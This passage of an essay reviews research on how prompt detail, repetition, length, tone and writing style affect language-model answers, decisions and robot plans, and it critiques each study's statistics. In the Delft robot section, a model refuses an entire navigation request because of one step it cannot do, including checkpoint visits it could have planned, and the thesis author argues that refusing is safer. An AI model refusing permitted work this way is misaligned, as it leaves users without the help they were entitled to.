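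The value of detail also seems to depend on the kind of task. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 create 30 reasoning tasks, six in each of five categories, and then rewrite each one twice to make it vaguer. The detailed versions averaged 124 tokens and the vaguest 57. GPT-4 and o3-mini answered the prompts, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

| Type of task | Vague prompt | Detailed prompt | Gain in points |
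|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 45% | 92% | 47 |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 86% | 36 |
| Understanding code | 48% | 77% | 29 |
| Common sense | 71% | 79% | 8 |
| Decision-making | 52% | 54% | 2 |

GPT-4 scored 60% on the vague prompts and 83% on the detailed ones, while o3-mini scored 34% and 68%. Telling the models to think step by step raised their scores on the vague prompts to 72% and 45%, which closed about half of the gap between vague and detailed prompts for GPT-4 and a third of it for o3-mini.

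The large gains in mathematics may be partly due to facts missing from the vaguer prompts. Kim's instruction for making a prompt vaguer was to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". Removing a constraint from a mathematics problem can change the answer or leave the problem without one, but the scoring still used the original answer. Nobody checked the tasks by hand. The category averages are also three to four points lower than the averages across all the models and prompting methods, although every category had the same number of tasks. The ranking of the categories is plausible, but the sizes of the gains are unreliable.

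### What people leave out

Kim's prompts were vague because GPT-4 had deleted parts of them, but people's own prompts are often vague because they haven't decided what they want. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, studied this with 72 people who had taken courses on writing software requirements. Each wrote a Python program with help from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half worked on a program that suggests free times for a meeting, and the other half on one that checks whether limited resources can cover a list of requests.

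Everyone working on a task got the same short description, which left a lot open. A third of the people could prompt ChatGPT however they liked. Another third first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a more demanding one, which also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, what should happen in unusual cases and how to choose between equally valid results. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program:

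| Preparation | Average number of failed tests |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5 |
| Basic template | 19.7 |
| Demanding template | 11.4 |

The basic template gave the request a structure but barely helped, while the demanding one cut failures by almost half. Violations of rules that must always hold fell the most, from 93% of the relevant tests to 31%. The number and length of people's prompts didn't explain the difference, so the extra content of the specifications is a better explanation than extra effort or words.

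In a simple comparison, the three groups differed by far more than chance would explain. In a statistical model that also accounted for the task, the demanding template still halved the expected number of failures, but the p-value rose from 0.029 to 0.205 after Holm's correction. The hidden tests may also have been unfair, because they covered some "plausible domain rules" that the description never stated. Users have unstated expectations too, but those are their own, whereas participants could fail by not guessing what the researchers had in mind.

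Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. People who had prepared nothing overestimated the share of tests their program would pass by 23 percentage points. People are unlikely to notice that a program breaks a rule they have never thought about. Those with the demanding template underestimated their program's share by 22 points.

A coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs commands in an existing project, can also look for missing information in the project itself. The rounding rule might be in an older function or in the tests. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) introduces a test that scores agents separately on clarifying the request, planning the change and writing the code. Separate scores help because a failed program looks much the same whether the agent misunderstood the request, planned badly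 or made a programming error.

### When expert wording gets in the way

Experts know which details matter, but they also tend to write in a compressed style. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studied that style in requirements engineering, the part of software development that defines what a system should do. The task was to classify 625 software requirements as functional or non-functional. A functional requirement describes something the system does, such as checking a form when a user submits it. A non-functional requirement describes a quality, such as responding within two seconds.

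Every prompt contained a definition of each class and the same few examples. Motger and colleagues started with 100 pairs of definitions. They asked a language model to reword each pair 90 times, each time to lower, keep or raise one of 30 linguistic measures, such as sentence length or the depth of the grammar. Five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then classified the requirements using each of the resulting 9,000 pairs.

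A statistical model based only on the language of the definitions accounted for 42% of the variation in the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases found. The best predictor of a low score was a high proportion of noun compounds, such as "system quality requirements", followed by long words and frequent use of "and". Some definitions listed as many as 23 items, often quality attributes from an international standard, such as "maintainability" and "portability".

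Variety of vocabulary made no difference. Sentence length, word length and the number of words predicted almost nothing by themselves, so length seems to matter mainly because long definitions tend to be dense. For Llama 3, however, the number of tokens was the strongest predictor. Motger and colleagues recommend unpacking the compounds, for instance into "requirements about system quality", and splitting up long lists.

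The researchers did not test that advice by unpacking the compounds and measuring the result, and dense definitions may differ from plain ones in content as well as grammar. The 42% could also be too high for entirely new definitions. The statistical model was trained and tested on different rewordings, but rewordings of the same original pair could appear in both sets, which makes prediction easier.

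This need not contradict the gains Xie and colleagues got from adding specialist terms to programming requests, since a term like "QuickSort" specifies which algorithm to use. A list of 23 quality attributes does little to help a model decide whether "respond within two seconds" describes an action or a quality, though it may be more complete than a short definition. An expert's prompt is likely to work better if it keeps the terms that affect the answer and puts everything else in ordinary sentences.

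### Words that add no information

Making a prompt longer helps when the added text supplies information that the model would otherwise get wrong. Added words that carry no information usually have no effect, although repeating the request can help a model that has to answer immediately. Added text does harm when the model treats irrelevant material in it as part of the task, and sometimes when it runs to thousands of tokens.

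Repeating a prompt can help because each token's vector draws only on earlier tokens. If a list of names comes before the question "What's the 25th name?", the names' vectors can't draw on the question. When the prompt is repeated, the names in the second copy come after the question in the first, so their vectors can draw on it.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repeating the whole prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly lowered it. In the task with the names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%, though most gains were much smaller. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gains came from the repeated content rather than the added length.

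When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the benefit of repeating the prompt almost disappeared, with five gains, one loss and 22 ties. A model that reasons first often begins by restating the question anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy by 3.09 percentage points when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but by only 0.67 with the default prompt. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku. Stating everything twice in a verbose request might bring some of this benefit, though these experiments repeated the text exactly.

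Warnings about long prompts mostly concern texts far longer than a wordy request. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With the prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Blank space also lowered accuracy in some cases. With 7,500 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, while a Gemini model gained almost 8.

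Blank space is a poor substitute for neutral filler text because it can lower accuracy much more. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compares different kinds of filler in a small Qwen model, which answered 59.1% of general knowledge questions correctly without filler. It scored 57.5% when neutral text brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when blank space did. Blank space had no such effect at 2,048 tokens.

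Du and colleagues also found that accuracy fell even when they hid the filler from the model entirely, which they took as evidence that length itself caused the drop. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* offers another explanation, which is that hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the token numbering that does not occur in training. In a test of finding information in a 32,000-token text, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all.

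The verbose MinionsLLM prompt has only seventeen words, so these findings give its author little reason to shorten it. Irrelevant content is a more realistic risk. When Pan and colleagues gave models comments written for a different problem, success fell by an average of 20.8 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for random text of the same length. The models seem to have followed the irrelevant comments, and success fell most on easy problems, which they could often have solved unaided. The comments appeared at the start of the model's own answer, where they may affect the output more than a stray remark in a request would.

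A stray remark can still change the result, though. Another student working on the planets task mentioned in the prompt that the first letter was a capital. The model treated this as part of what makes something a planet, and the function failed its tests. The student deleted the line, changed nothing else, and the next function passed.

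## Tone, formality and grammar

A polite phrase or an insult in a prompt doesn't change the task, and neither do most spelling mistakes, grammatical errors or dialect features. But the model receives them all as tokens, so any of them could affect its answer.

### Politeness and accuracy

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that rudeness seemed to improve accuracy. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, with answers, and then set the tone by adding a phrase before each question. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no added phrase. GPT-4o answered each version ten times, giving only the letter of its choice. Its accuracy rose steadily with rudeness,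 from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones.

With 50 questions, a difference of four percentage points is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar reported very small p-values, but their tests treated the ten runs as the sample, and repeating the same questions adds little evidence about other questions. If the very rude wording corrected two wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, that would be about as surprising as two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time (p = 0.5). Some of the rude phrases also included instructions about how to work, such as "try to focus".

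In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the very polite and very rude phrases on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions from a standard academic test. The questions covered six subjects, including anatomy, philosophy and law. This time rudeness usually lowered scores slightly. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five, and nearly all the differences were under two points.

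Only four of the study's 54 comparisons between tones within a subject were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The largest significant difference was in philosophy, where Llama scored 3.2 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. In the same subject, GPT-4o mini scored 2.1 points lower with very polite prompts than with neutral ones.

The pooled results are more informative because they largely rule out a large effect. When Cai and colleagues combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, the upper end of every model's 95% confidence interval put the advantage of very rude prompts over very polite ones at no more than about 1.2 points. Dobariya and Kumar's four-point gain came from GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, so this isn't strictly a failed replication. Still, the bigger test doesn't support the idea that insults improve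 answers.

An older experiment by Yin and colleagues (2024), which Dobariya and Kumar discuss, used eight levels of politeness. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse with the rudest prompts, one of which called the model a scumbag. GPT-4 scored lowest at level 3 (73.9%) and highest at level 4 (79.1%), while its scores for the rudest and politest prompts differed by less than a point. The five-point jump between neighbouring levels looks more like an effect of the particular words than of politeness itself, which should change accuracy fairly smoothly from one level to the next if it mattered.

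Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested politeness in Hindi and Spanish as well as English. Their dataset, PLUM, has 1,500 prompts that range from "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain" to a bare "Explain quantum entanglement." Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered each prompt after a polite conversation, after a rude one and with no prior conversation. The researchers scored the 22,500 responses for quality from 0 to 1.

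In English, scores were 0.030 higher when the earlier conversation was polite rather than rude, but the politeness of the prompt itself made no statistically reliable difference. In Hindi, neither had a reliable effect. In Spanish, blunt or challenging prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to a preference for direct, expressive language in Spanish conversation.

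The quality score is weak evidence for that explanation, though the explanation is possible. The score averages eight automatic measures, such as grammar, readability and how smoothly one sentence follows another, and none of them measures factual accuracy. A fluent but wrong account of entanglement could outscore a correct one. One of the eight is how closely a response resembles the questions that came before it, so a civil response may lose points after a rude conversation simply because it doesn't resemble the rude questions. That measure was one of the two that fell most after rude conversations.

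So the apparent effect of politeness varies with the model, the language, the subject and the definition of a good answer. No general rule, whether "be polite" or "be rude", has held across all of them. For factual questions in English, tone probably changes average accuracy by one or two percentage points at most, in a direction nobody can predict. The three newer experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Dobariya and Kumar suspected that more advanced models would respond to the content of a question regardless of its tone, but they had only preliminary results for one such model, OpenAI's o3.

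Spelling deserves more attention than politeness. Typos and similar noise in Romanou and colleagues' worst-case tests lowered GPT-5's performance far more than any change of tone lowered a model's performance in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

### Decisions about people

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question or its handling of a customer's complaint should not depend on who wrote the prompt. But people's writing varies with their age, schooling and income, so a model that responds to writing style can treat groups differently without being told who belongs to them.

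Priest (2026) tested this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* with the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics. The researcher keeps the content the same, varies how it is expressed and sees whether people judge the speaker differently. Hofmann and colleagues used the technique in 2024 to study how language models respond to dialect. According to Priest's summary, the models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but did not show this prejudice when the text mentioned race explicitly.

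Priest took complaints about financial companies from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. Priest instructed both models to preserve every fact. The main test covered 1,000 complaints, which produced 72,000 rewrites. Priest fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before running the test.

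Three systems then decided whether each customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy, or money. The two GPT models named one outcome, while a commercial model called Jev gave a probability for each.

Styles meant to sound older, college-educated or of higher status got slightly more generous decisions. Rural and urban styles did equally well. The largest gap in award rates was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o mini's decisions on the college and high-school styles. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier exploratory round, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low status. Because GPT-4o mini rarely awarded money, that gap meant 8.3% fewer awards for the low-status style.

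The results for individual complaints are more worrying:

| System | Chance that two versions of a complaint get different decisions about money | Complaints where the 36 styles did not all get the same decision about money | Effect of changing the facts, compared with the largest style gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 14.6% | 49 times as large |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 22.9% | 387 times as large |
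| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 75 times as large |

For the last column, Priest compared complaints edited to include a documented bank error with complaints edited to make the problem the customer's own fault. Changing these facts affected all three systems' responses far more than changing the style did.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap between groups, as they do in a model's average accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 complaints, three win money only in the college style and another three only in the high-school style. The gap between the styles is zero, but six people's outcomes depend on how they wrote. GPT-4o mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases. If it had done so at random, two versions of a complaint would have got different decisions about 16% of the time (2 × 0.086 × 0.914). The actual rate was much lower, at 3.8%, but some customers would still lose a refund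 because of their phrasing.

Social style accounts for only a small part of this instability. Priest broke down the variation in the probabilities of a money award that Jev assigned to different versions of the same complaint. Social-style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for about 1.6% of the variation. Differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47%, and another 39% came mostly from the wording of the particular version. When GPT-4o mini decided some cases again from identical text, it repeated its earlier decision 97.2% of the time.

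The rewrites didn't preserve the facts perfectly either. Priest had two other models compare a sample of them with the original complaints. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could reasonably affect the remedy in 3.3% of the sampled rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they seldom flagged the same ones. Excluding every flagged rewrite only slightly reduced how often GPT-4o mini gave two versions of a complaint different decisions, from 5.0% to 4.7%.

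If differences in writing style cause the gaps between groups, removing those differences should close the gaps. To test this, Priest had GPT-4o mini rewrite 500 complaints, in all 36 styles, in one plain, neutral and polite style before any decision. In GPT-4o mini's decisions, the gap between college and high-school styles shrank by 94%, and the gap between high- and low-status styles shrank by 87%. The facts of the complaints affected its decisions almost as strongly as before. But a rerun with 100 of the complaints was too small to confirm the reductions. With Jev, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps, so the younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

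Rewriting prompts in a standard style didn't make individual decisions reliably steadier. The rewrite is itself a paraphrase, and its incidental wording can also affect the decision. Priest also added a formal business version and a simple everyday version, then took a majority vote over the three. This cut disagreement about money in GPT-4o mini's decisions from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

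In medicine, how a patient writes can be harder to separate from the facts. Gourabathina and colleagues argued in *The Medium Is the Message* (2025) that non-clinical information shapes language models' clinical decisions. Clinical language models lose accuracy when patients speak for themselves, according to *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026). Three medical professionals checked that study's cases, including whether they preserved the clinical facts. This check is especially important because everyday words are often less exact about symptoms. For example, "My chest feels funny" gives a doctor less information than "I have pressure behind my breastbone".

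### Does the model work out who is writing?

One explanation for Priest's gaps is that the model infers the writer's education or status from the style and favours some people over others. Some of the evidence supports this. On the three-step scale from no action to money, GPT-4o mini's education gap was 0.053 of a step where Jev could recognise the education level the style was meant to convey, but only 0.009 where Jev couldn't, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Jev's guesses about the writer also followed vocabulary, grammar and politeness much more closely than the content of the complaint.

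However, GPT-4o mini guessed that 96% of the versions were written by someone young and 92% by someone with a college education, although half were meant to sound old and half were meant to sound like people who had finished only high school. Its decisions still varied with the style, so the variation is unlikely to come from marking down people it has identified as less educated, unless it makes some distinction that its labels don't reveal.

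The model may treat complaints differently without inferring anything about the writer. Courteous and well-organised complaints may have had better outcomes in its training text, and it could reproduce that pattern directly. Priest's statistical breakdown of GPT-4o mini's decisions is compatible with this. The education gap was 0.032 of a step, of which delivery (features such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness) accounted for 0.014, the organisation of the complaint for 0.010 and its content for only 0.002. These features tend to occur together, so the breakdown can't show whether grammar or politeness mattered more, or that either caused the gap.

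Instructing a model to ignore the writer's background might help if its output depends on what it infers about that background, but may not address the cause if the output depends directly on how polished the sentences are.

No one has tested either explanation with real writers. Language models wrote Priest's 36 styles, and a model's imitation of a poor, rural 20-year-old's writing may be a caricature. Priest also varied education and status, not expertise. A prompt full of technical terms might lead a model to assume knowledge the user lacks and leave out an explanation, but the complaint experiment couldn't detect that because its systems returned only a decision.

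### How the reply changes

When a model writes a full reply, the user's manner can affect the reply's length, tone and firmness. According to a summary by Mehta and colleagues, Quan and Chen (2024) found that ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. Elsweiler and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conversations about cooking and found that users with an engagement-seeking style got longer replies that contained less information for their length.

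Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, studied firmness, by which they mean how far a model commits itself to a view. They put 104 questions and claims, from facts of chemistry to matters of taste, to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each item came in five wordings. One asked what experts generally hold, another asked for the model's personal position, and a third asked neutrally for its "take". Two judge models labelled every sentence of the replies as reported information, the model's own view or filler. Liu and Ren then calculated, leaving out the filler:

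share of own views = own-view sentences / (own-view sentences + reporting sentences)

All eight models expressed more of their own views when asked for a personal position than when asked about expert opinion. The increase ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55 for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller Google model. The two questions are different, so the change is mostly what a user would want.

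Asking for the model's "take" is closer to a paraphrase of asking for its personal position, since both are requests for its opinion. The "take" wording produced almost no phrases such as "I think". Yet in most of the models, 27% to 48% of the sentences counted were the model's own views, nearly all of them stated without such a phrase.

Models also replied more firmly when the user sounded confident. One wording added "I personally believe the answer is fairly clear-cut" and asked whether the model agreed. Replies to it contained almost as much opinion as replies to the direct request for a personal position, and more in three of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, when GLM-5, a Chinese model, discussed whether experts make better policy, its own views made up 38% of the reply to the neutral wording, 40% when the prompt asked for its position and 60% when the user sounded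 sure. The user never said which answer was clear-cut, so the model had no stated opinion to agree with.

The models' positions often changed too. Liu and Ren had a judge model label each reply as positive, negative, neutral or taking no stance. They then measured how well the labels matched across the three wordings that allowed an opinion. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.22 and 0.49. Some mismatches were only shifts from neutral to mildly positive. Each prompt ran just once, so random variation also contributed, and no human checked the labels. Even so, someone who wants a model's opinion on a disputed question would do well to ask in more than one way.

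### What a developer says it wants

Developers want some of this adaptation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. It describes the foundation of this approach as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

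OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reasons that replies should suit each user's preferences, language and culture, and that the user's feedback and context show what those preferences are. By that standard, a plain reply to a plainly worded question is good behaviour.

The Model Spec limits how far a model should act on such evidence. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In one example, a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' arguments, because the remark wasn't a request for partisan coverage. Spelling and grammar are much weaker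 evidence than an explicit statement like that, so they give a model even less reason to change the substance of an answer.

A model that relies on information about a user should let them see and correct its assumptions. Infobae gives the example of a user comparing job offers who has previously said that predictable hours matter. The model can take this into account if it makes clear that it is doing so. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that, in OpenAI's view, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

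Priest's complainants would have reason to wonder. However, those systems were making decisions for someone else rather than helping the complainant, and both GPT models are older than the new Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

Thezvi's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Phrasing style creates many difficult cases. For example, someone with shaky spelling might ask whether a landlord can keep their deposit. Short sentences without legal terms would probably help. But if the model also leaves out the deadline for making a claim to keep the answer simple, the user has no way of noticing the omission and could miss the deadline.

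## When a model turns the request into a robot's plan or program

The phrasing of a request affects a robot's plan only if it changes which steps the plan contains, their order or the numbers that go with them. This makes its effects easier to check than in an essay or advice.

### From a sentence to a behaviour tree

Before a model can plan, a programmer has to decide what the robot can do. The simulated robots in MinionsLLM can check whether they detect or hold a good part or a scrap part, and whether they are in a particular area. They can pick up a part, drop it, head for an area, wander at random or stop. The model builds its plan from these checks and actions, but it doesn't write the code that carries out the actions.

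A formal grammar then sets out how the items may fit together. Two kinds of node control the flow. A *sequence* runs its branches in order and stops as soon as one fails, while a *selector* tries its branches in order until one succeeds. In simplified form, Garcia Rincon and Ferrante use these rules:

- A tree is one selector or one sequence.
- A selector contains one or more sequences, and may end with a single action as a fallback.
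- A sequence contains any number of conditions followed by one or two actions. It may also start with an action.

The model writes the tree in a text format called XML. For "Find a good part and pick it up", a correct tree could look like this:

```
Selector
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: is a good part in range?
│   └── Action: pick up the part
└── Action: wander at random
```

For "Find a good part", a model could reasonably write this instead:

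```
Selector
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: is a good part in range?
│   └── Action: stop moving
└── Action: wander at random
```

*BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes how such a tree runs. A program sends a regular signal, called a tick, from the top of the tree down through its branches, and each node that receives it reports success, failure or "running". In both trees above, the condition fails while no good part is in range. The sequence therefore fails too, and the selector runs its fallback, which makes the robot wander. Once a good part comes into range, the first robot picks it up and the second stops beside it.

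Before any of this happens, the software checks that the tree follows the grammar and uses only actions the robot has. *CommandSwarm* (2026), which describes a similar system for groups of robots, gives this ability to reject invalid trees as a reason to use behaviour trees. The check would catch a tree that told the robot to weld the part, because welding isn't one of its actions. But the grammar contains no record of what the user wanted, so both trees above pass, even though the second is a plan for a different task.

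### What the MinionsLLM experiment measured

Garcia Rincon and Ferrante wanted to know whether fine-tuning on automatically generated examples would make small models better at writing these trees. They built two training sets, both starting from empty tree structures. A script drew ten random digits and used them to choose among the grammar's options. For example, if a rule has two options, the digit 7 selects the second, because 7 divided by 2 leaves a remainder of 1 and the options are numbered from 0.

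In both methods, an OpenAI model wrote the layman prompts, and no laypeople were involved. In Method A, the script filled the empty slots with random conditions and actions of the right type, and the model then reworded the script's technical prompt in layman style. In Method B, the model received the empty structure, generated a task to suit it, filled in the slots and described the task. That description became the layman prompt.

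The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on either set. They gave every version three tasks in all three styles, with zero, one or two worked examples in the prompt. Besides "Find", the tasks were "Clean", which meant taking scrap parts to the waste area, and "Maintain", which added bringing good parts to storage.

| Measure | Original | Method A | Method B |
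|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trees, all sizes | 39.5% | 85.2% | 92.6% |
| Task performance, 1 billion | 0.0% | 20.4% | 40.8% |
| Task performance, 4 billion | 16.7% | 25.9% | 42.8% |
| Task performance, 12 billion | 30.9% | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| Task performance, all sizes | 15.8% | 26.5% | 48.8% |

The paper's conclusion misprints the last figure as 40.8%, which is the smallest model's score. The 33-point gain reported in the same sentence only fits 48.8%. All the published averages also seem slightly too high, because they match the sum of the seven task scores divided by six. Dividing by seven gives 13.6% for the original models and 41.9% for Method B, which leaves the comparison much the same.

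Some of the improvement came from getting the format right. The original 1-billion-parameter model never wrote a valid tree, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it interpreted the requests. For the largest model, Method A raised the share of valid trees from 59.3% to 88.9%, but raised task performance only from 30.9% to 33.3%. Method B, where each tree was meant to serve a purpose, doubled the largest model's task performance.

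The paper does not show which of the three styles works best, because its published tables pool their results. The styles can be compared only where a pooled figure is 0% or 100%, since every style must then have scored the same.

No robot delivered a part to the waste area or to storage with any model, so no phrasing of the request got a robot to complete either of the harder tasks. On "Find" without worked examples, both fine-tuned versions scored 100% at all three sizes, so the layman prompts must have worked too. If the layman test prompt was the one the paper prints, which stops at "find a good part", the fine-tuned models added the missing pick-up step. They could have learned this from their training data, because the researchers kept only trees that achieved some minimal result in simulation, and picking up a part is the most obvious such result.

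Between those extremes, the results don't support any conclusion about style. The percentages are consistent with one tree for each combination of model, task, style and number of examples (39.5% is 32 out of 81). Even if the paper had reported scores by style, each style would have had only nine trees per model size.

Worked examples raised the original models' scores but, surprisingly, lowered those of the Method B models. On the four scores for picking things up, the original models averaged 8% without examples and 46% with two. The Method B models averaged 83% without examples, 56% with one and 78% with two. Garcia Rincon and Ferrante suspect that the fine-tuned models copied the example they had just been given instead of relying on their training.

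That doesn't seem to be a general rule. Izzo and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 5,204 trees, and one worked example raised its success from 44 to 48 of 52 tasks. An example also helped two much larger 2025 models without this training: GPT-5 in "thinking" mode went from 37 to 44 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 34 to 44. As in MinionsLLM, a language model wrote the task descriptions in the training data.

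### Goals or waypoints: the Delft study

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports results by type of prompt. For the study, 226 master's students in robotics and mechanical engineering wrote the prompts as instructions for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Some worked alone and most in small groups. They typed on their phones and had one attempt per task.

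The robot moved on a grid of 7 rows and 13 columns, almost always in simulation. With each instruction, the model received the robot's position and a map of the obstacles and checkpoints. It had to reply with a list of cells to move to, or with "FAIL" and a reason. The robot's only action was moving to a cell. When one prompt asked the robot to visit every checkpoint and then spin once, the model refused the whole request, including the checkpoint visits, which it could have planned.

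There were three tasks:

1. Visit checkpoints A, B and C in any order.
2. Visit them in alphabetical order without entering any cell twice.
3. Do the same with a fourth checkpoint, D.

Dicke sorted the prompts by how much of the planning the user had done. A high-level goal stated only the result and the rules, for example "Visit all checkpoints without hitting obstacles or leaving the grid." A low-level plan gave at least three coordinates, or the movement commands themselves. Hybrid prompts gave one or two coordinates or a hint about the route, and ambiguous ones gave relative steps such as "up 3, right 2".

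For the first task, students wrote prompts for two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answers straight away, while Gemini 2.5 Pro works through the problem in text before answering. A run succeeded if the robot reached every checkpoint without a collision, a diagonal move or a step off the grid. These are the success rates, with the number of prompts in brackets:

| Type of prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
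|---|---|---|
| Low-level plan | 38.1% (42) | 46.9% (27) |
| Hybrid | 0.0% (10) | 60.0% (10) |
| Ambiguous steps | 25.0% (12) | 50.0% (4) |
| High-level goal | 13.6% (59) | 52.0% (82) |
| All prompts | 22.0% (123) | 51.5% (123) |

Flash-Lite could often turn a user's route into commands but seldom found a route by itself. It did 24 points better with low-level plans than with high-level goals, a gap unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004). Choosing between plans and goals made no clear difference to the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on an easy task. Dicke describes it as showing the opposite pattern, but its gap of five points could easily be chance, since the smaller group had only 27 prompts.

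Flash-Lite's plans ran into an obstacle in 61.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 31.7%. Dicke argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning model, was safer partly because it tended to refuse rather than produce an unsafe plan. The first task gives little support for this, since the two models refused almost equally often (4.1% and 5.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have had fewer collisions mainly because it planned better.

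The comparison between the models is flawed because students wrote a separate prompt for each. The workshop procedure describes this and the counts in the table confirm it, although one passage of the thesis says that both models received the same prompts. The instructors had explained beforehand how the models differed, which may be why more students gave Flash-Lite a detailed route. This probably raised Flash-Lite's overall success rate. If Flash-Lite had received the same mix of prompt types as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its success rate for each type unchanged, its overall rate would have been about 18% instead of 22%.

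#### When the route gets harder

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did the second and third tasks. Dicke reports the success of each style relative to the average for the task. On the hardest task, low-level plans did 1.61 times as well as average and high-level goals 0.68 times. Converting these ratios into percentages gives:

| Type of prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level plan | 47% | 39% | 35% |
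| High-level goal | 52% | 34% | 15% |
| All prompts | 51.5% | 33.7% | 22.0% |

The success rate fell by more than two thirds from the first task to the third when prompts gave high-level goals, but by only about a quarter when they gave low-level plans. Dicke concludes that people have to do more of the planning themselves as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do. This is plausible, since a user who supplies a workable route for four checkpoints has already solved most of the problem.

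The evidence for this is weak, though. Only 15 of the 124 prompts for the hardest task were low-level plans. Each prompt ran three times, but the settings made the runs nearly identical, so the repeats add little evidence. Counting each prompt once gives a p-value of roughly 0.07 for the gap between low-level plans and high-level goals.

The students also chose their own style, so prompts that wrote out a route may have done well because the students who chose that style were more careful or better at spatial puzzles. Before the second task, the instructors advised everyone to give the model hints such as "approach A from the top". By the third task, the students had also seen two rounds of good and bad examples.

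The labels are another weak point. A language model assigned them, and Dicke reports that they matched his own in nine cases out of ten. The lists he prints show two mismatches. In one, the model labelled a prompt a high-level goal even though it begins "Walk to row 0 and stay in the same column" and continues step by step to the last checkpoint. Another student listed the coordinates of the obstacles and targets, although the model already had the map, and asked it to work out the path. Dicke and the labelling model both counted this as a low-level plan, but the student had planned nothing. Errors like these probably shrink the measured difference between the styles, so the true effect of supplying a route could be larger than the table shows.

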